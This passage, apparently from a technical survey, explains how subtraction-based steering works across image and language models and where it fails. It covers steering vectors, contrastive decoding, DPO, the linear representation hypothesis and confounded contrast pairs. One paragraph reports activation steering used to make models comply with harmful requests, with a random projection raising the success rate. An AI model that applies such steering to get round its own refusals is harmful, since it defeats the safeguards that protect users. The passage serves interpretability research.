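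Steering came close to DPO in the same tests. Subtracting a single toxicity direction from GPT-2's last layer lowered the toxicity score to 0.245 and affected fluency nearly the same as DPO did. The comparison favours steering, though, because Lee and colleagues had used the same direction to generate the toxic half of the training pairs. DPO might look less like a steering vector when trained on preference pairs that don't all differ along one direction.

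### Training a vector with the DPO loss

BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization) trains a steering vector to be reversible. It freezes the model and optimizes only the vector, using a DPO loss that covers both adding and subtracting it. Adding the vector should make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Researchers who instead build the vector by averaging paired activations can only check afterwards whether subtraction works.

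Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, also trained their vector instead of averaging activations. Adding it makes Llama 3.1 70B seek a personal relationship with the user, and subtracting it makes the model cold and formal. In a test with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily as the strength went from −1 to 1, with no significant loss of coherence. But in a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, people found moderately warm versions the most engaging and grew most attached to them, while the warmest version put some of them off.

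## What the methods assume about concepts, and how pushing away fails

Each method subtracts something different, and each works only if the concept behaves in a particular way.

| Method | Subtraction | What must be true | Typical artifact | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | Noise prediction for the wanted prompt minus that for the unwanted one | The unwanted concept can go without taking wanted features with it | Lost features, distorted pictures | Strength that depends on the image |
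| Contrastive decoding | Strong model's logits minus weak model's | The weak model shares the strong one's faults but not its strengths | Nonsense tokens | Discarding tokens the strong model finds unlikely |
| Contrast with a corrupted image | Logits for the clean image minus those for the corrupted one | Corruption brings out the hallucination | Extra "yes" answers | A corruption that exposes the language model's bias |
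| Steering vector | Average activations of positive examples minus those of negative ones | The concept lies along one direction, and the examples differ only in it | Reversed effects on some inputs, changes in other behaviours | Cleaner pairs, steering only where needed |
| DPO | Change in log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one | The difference between the answers reflects the preference | Chosen answers become less likely | Filtering pairs, rewarding chosen answers directly |

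These conditions rest on four assumptions: a concept is a single direction, the reverse direction represents the concept's absence, the two sides differ only in the concept, and one steering strength works for every input.

### A concept as one direction

Steering vectors depend most on this assumption. Negative prompts and contrastive decoding need it less, because they recompute the difference at every step.

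Researchers call the assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) made it precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, using pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". If $\gamma$ is a token's vector in the output layer and $\lambda$ is the final hidden state, the token's logit is $\lambda\cdot\gamma$. The hypothesis has three versions.

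In the subspace version, the difference between "queen" and "king" and the difference between "woman" and "man" are both positive multiples of one vector, $\bar\gamma$. They must be positive multiples because swapping the words reverses the direction. The measurement version, in which the hidden state reveals the concept, follows directly:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot(\gamma_{\text{queen}}-\gamma_{\text{king}}) = a\,(\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma), \qquad a>0$$

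In the intervention version, adding a vector $\bar\lambda$ to the hidden state changes only this concept. That requires $\bar\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma$ to be positive for the concept and zero for every concept that can vary independently of it.

The vector used to measure a concept may therefore differ from the one used to steer toward it. Suppose $\bar\gamma$ is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for capital letters. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it also makes "King" more likely relative to "king" by the same amount. Adding (1, −1) changes only the gender.

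Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, mostly grammatical forms and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences within word pairs lined up better than differences between random words. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

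They also showed that training doesn't fix the angles between these vectors. Stretching the token vectors and shrinking the hidden states to match changes the angles but leaves every probability the same. Cosine similarity in the output layer therefore has no fixed meaning, and Ong and colleagues found that it predicts side effects poorly. Park and colleagues propose another way to measure angles, under which most independent concepts are nearly at right angles. But the LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that such right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. The interventions are therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the angles are.

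These results cover single words at the output layer, whereas developers usually steer middle layers toward traits such as honesty. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness doesn't correspond to any pair of tokens, and that one pair can stand for several concepts. Other concepts, such as whether a text is about an animal, have no natural opposite, so *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) had to extend the definition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, and evidence for one needn't support another.

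Some concepts need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that no rotation or shift can split into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these two models use such circles to calculate with days and months.

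When the days of the week lie on a circle, no single vector can mean "one day later", because the seven steps from each day to the next lead back to the start and so average to zero. Pushing away from Monday also affects the other days unequally. If the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday's direction has a cosine of 0.62 with Monday's, so the push lowers Tuesday too and raises Thursday and Friday most.

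One response is to steer along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curve through the days of the week. Steering along it moves the model through the days in order, for example from Tuesday to Friday, while steering in a straight line takes the model far from its normal behaviour. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found something similar when steering a model from predicting numbers around 300 to numbers around 700. On a straight path, the predictions were spread too widely when they centred on 500.

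But a smooth curve through seven points doesn't prove that the places between them mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, changed it more smoothly. They also tested whether the gaps between days stand for times of day. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

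A difference in averages can also miss a concept completely. Suppose honest answers all sit at 0 along some direction, and dishonest answers sit at −2 and 2 in equal numbers. The two groups are easy to tell apart, but both averages are 0. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, first pass the activations through a random nonlinear map, which can turn a difference in spread into a difference in averages. When they steered every token to make models comply with harmful requests, adding this map raised the success rate on every model they tested, by at most about six percentage points. Braun likewise suspects that steering vectors are unreliable where a straight shift is too simple for how a model represents a behaviour.

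### The reversed direction as absence

Subtracting a steering vector removes a concept only if the opposite direction represents its absence. Concept erasure in image models relies on the same assumption, because it trains the model toward a reversed prediction. An ordinary negative prompt relies on it less, since the main prompt still describes what to draw.

Networks can represent absence in other ways. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that attention layers in the middle of a model mainly build a representation of the negated answer and less often suppress the positive one. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes neurons that respond when a concept is absent. Such a neuron can have a constant input that keeps it active and a negative connection that switches it off when the concept appears. Pushing activations away from a concept doesn't necessarily reproduce either pattern.

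Even a direction that detects a concept well can have the wrong sign for steering. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, searched the attention heads of three models for vectors that suppress a concept when added. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B scored a random positive example above a random negative one 97% of the time, yet adding it made the model choose fewer wealth-seeking answers. Because they deliberately selected three such vectors for each of 15 combinations of model and concept, the results don't show how common the problem is. They also built these vectors from answer letters, which can mislead.

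But their remedy worked in free-form text. Before the model writes anything, they check whether adding a head's vector strengthens or weakens the concept's signal in later heads, and reverse the vector if the signal weakens. This improved Inference-Time Intervention in 27 of 30 tests. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the difference vector alone can't determine the sign of the effect.

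Subtraction sometimes works. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained vectors to promote concepts and then applied them with negative strength, which suppressed the concepts without further training. However, a prompt telling the model to avoid the concept worked best.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) found that promoting useful units worked better than damping the least useful ones on three reasoning tests. On COPA, promotion raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.8%, while damping raised it only to 71.6%. On WinoGrande, the two were almost equal. This is only indirect evidence about pushing away from an unwanted concept, because damping the least useful units is a different operation.

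### Two sides that differ only in the concept

All the methods rely on some version of this assumption. Contrastive decoding needs a weak model that differs from the strong one in its faults, and preference training needs answers that differ in the qualities people prefer. When the corrupted image in visual contrastive decoding failed to isolate hallucinations, random numbers worked better than the contrast.

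In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) skewed their data toward an unrelated topic to measure the damage this causes. They took ten concepts from AxBench, grouped the instructions into five topics, and built vectors from two sets of examples, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Each vector was the average activation for the concept minus the average over all concepts.

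| Vector, data | AxBench score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Average difference, natural mix | 0.565 |
| Average difference, one topic dominant | 0.306 |
| The same, with the topic direction deleted | 0.583 |
| Contrastive covariance method, one topic dominant | 0.543 |

With the skewed data, the average difference had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the planted topic's direction. Deleting that direction restored the score, so the topic had caused the loss.

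Deleting it requires knowing the topic in advance, which developers usually don't. The contrastive covariance method instead compares how activations vary. Let $S_t$ record the variation among examples of the target concept, measured from the overall average, and $\bar S$ the typical variation among examples of the other concepts. The method finds the leading directions of

$$S_t - r\,\bar S$$

where $r$ sets how heavily to penalise variation found in the other concepts, and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions. The cosine similarity with the planted topic fell to 0.07. The method needs examples of several other concepts for comparison. It beat every other steering method across three models and four tasks, but a simple prompt still did better on AxBench, with 0.97 against 0.78 on Llama 3.1 8B.

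If both sides of every pair shared a topic, the topic would cancel out. Other differences are harder to match. *AutoLexSteer* assumes that the two sides often differ in length, syntax, answer format and framing, and it automatically builds better pairs. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", it gives the model a list of clues for each word. Both lists include "money" and "finance", but the list for "bank" adds "teller" and the list for "treasury" adds "bonds".

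Filters then discard lists that give away the answer, differ in length by more than two tokens, or overlap too much with other lists. They also discard pairs that can't be distinguished using the model's activations. Only about a quarter of the pairs remain. On Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting vectors scored 1.28 out of 2 for steering relevant sentences toward the target word, compared with 0.43 for a simple difference between word embeddings. On unrelated sentences, they scored only 0.18. This comparison doesn't isolate the filters' effect.

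Careful wording can't prevent every confound. A developer might build a vector for correctness by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for right ones. If the model's mistakes fall mostly in one category, the vector will largely encode that category, as *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the vector may just push the model toward answering "yes, it follows". Possible remedies include balancing the categories across right and wrong answers, swapping the labels, and removing the direction that encodes the label, though removing that direction may leave little of use, as Gao and colleagues found with answer letters.

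Vocabulary is another confound. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for mathematical concepts from texts about each one. Related concepts had similar vectors, but word statistics from the texts captured these relationships at least as well. Once Gangloff removed what the word statistics explained, the vectors no longer reflected the relationships. The vectors also didn't show which of two concepts includes the other, although the model's activations did show whether a given object was an instance of a mathematical structure.

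### One strength for every input

Fixed-strength negative prompts, contrastive decoding and steering vectors all make this assumption. In image generation, a negative prompt that acts before an object has formed can cause the model to generate that object. Dynamic Negative Guidance varies the guidance strength, partly to avoid pushing away from a concept that isn't present.

Gangloff found that in a 32-billion-parameter model, vectors for broader mathematical concepts affected texts about narrower ones only when the added vector was between 0.15 and 0.55 times as long as a typical activation. Above that range, the text became incoherent, and the concept's measured presence no longer matched the direction of the push.

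Even within the range, the text changed little. In a 7-billion-parameter model, adding the vector raised mentions of the broader concept from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words. On prompts where the concept wasn't already relevant, its name still almost never appeared. Gangloff contrasts this with earlier work on emotion vectors, which reported large effects from a strength of 0.05. The models and measures differed, but a strength that works for one concept may be useless for another.

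Several methods vary the steering strength with the input. *GAPS* (2026) selects which tokens to steer and which entries of the activation vector to change. It matched or improved the balance between behaviour change and lost ability in all eight combinations of model, method and task. Jafari and colleagues' method also varies the direction of the shift, and it beat prompting on AxBench for all six models. On Gemma-2-2B, the overall score rose from 1.05 to 1.51, although the score for following the user's instruction fell from 1.77 to 1.47. Their method also trains on many preference pairs, so the gain may not come from flexibility alone.

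DPO already adjusts the push to each pair during training, but users can't adjust the finished model's strength for a particular prompt.

### Causes of artifacts and their remedies

Different causes can produce the same symptom, such as incoherent text, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

**An unbounded push can favor rare outputs.** This is why the grey static and "NetMessage" scored highest. In language models, the plausibility constraint's cut-off prevents this. Image samplers and steered activations have no comparable probability to check, so developers limit the size of the push instead, as in Normalized Attention Guidance and ContrastiveCFG. Limiting its size doesn't ensure that its direction is right. *Curveball Steering* (2026) argues that steering in a straight line can take activations outside the region the model normally uses, and steers along a curved path to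 keep them inside.

Pushing a model away from a concept can make other outputs more likely, including ones that aren't rare. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that calculates how much each concept adds to each token's logit. Subtracting a publishing concept lowers the logits of words about publishing, but it also raises those of unrelated words that the concept had been lowering. The remedy is to subtract only the positive contributions.

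In a made-up example, the concept adds 2 to the logit of "editor", 0 to that of "the" and −2 to that of "gravel".

| Token | Before | Full subtraction | Positive contributions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| editor | 50% | 7% | 12% |
| the | 44% | 46% | 77% |
| gravel | 6% | 47% | 11% |

The usual plausibility constraint wouldn't help, because the initial probability of "gravel" is already more than a tenth of the highest probability. Specifying a wanted alternative addresses the cause more directly. Sentiment steering did this by adding a model of positive film reviews, and concept erasure did it by choosing a replacement concept. In preference training, where displacement can turn "No" into "Yes", a supervised term for the chosen answer has a similar role.

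**Loss of what both sides share.** Steering away from huskies can spoil a picture of a malamute. In the extreme case, an adversarial prompt leads to the same noise prediction as the negative prompt, and the guidance formula gives

$$(1+w)\,\epsilon_- - w\,\epsilon_- = \epsilon_-$$

The sampler then draws what the negative prompt was supposed to prevent, at any strength. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) moves the prediction toward the unprompted one whenever the predictions for the wanted and negative prompts are close to each other. The unprompted prediction ignores what the user asked for, so the user may get an unrelated picture. When the overlap is harmless, as with the malamute, it makes more sense to keep the wanted prediction and weaken the push away from the negative prompt. O'Brien and Lewis's formula applies the same idea when both language models favour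 a correct token.

A vector built from a contrast may mainly represent a topic or an answer letter instead of the intended concept. Cut-offs, caps and variable strength can't repair such a vector, and they can hide the fault. For example, the plausibility constraint produced gains that researchers had credited to the contrast. Cleaner pairs address the cause, as does a second model that shares the confound, such as the non-toxic expert in the detoxification experiments. Tests with swapped labels and random vectors of equal length can show whether the concept itself causes the effect.

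### Limits of the analogy

Image and language models can use the same steering formula, but they differ in what it can undo. An image sampler revises the whole picture at every step, so a negative prompt can remove an object that has started to form. A language model normally can't change a word after generating it. Starting the negative prompt a few steps late therefore makes sense for images but has no direct counterpart in text.

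The methods also have different neutral points. An image model's neutral point is what it predicts with no prompt, while a steering vector's depends on the examples someone chose.

What counts as a clean pair differs between steering and preference training. For a steering vector, the two sides should differ clearly in the trait and be alike in everything else. Razin and colleagues' filter uses overall similarity to remove pairs of two refusals, which don't differ in the trait. But overall similarity doesn't distinguish a difference in the trait from a difference in topic or style, so a filter that prevents displacement may still leave confounds in the data.

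Preference training also spreads a mistake further, because it changes the model's weights and can therefore affect prompts unlike any in the training data. Undoing the change means restoring an earlier copy of the model or training again.
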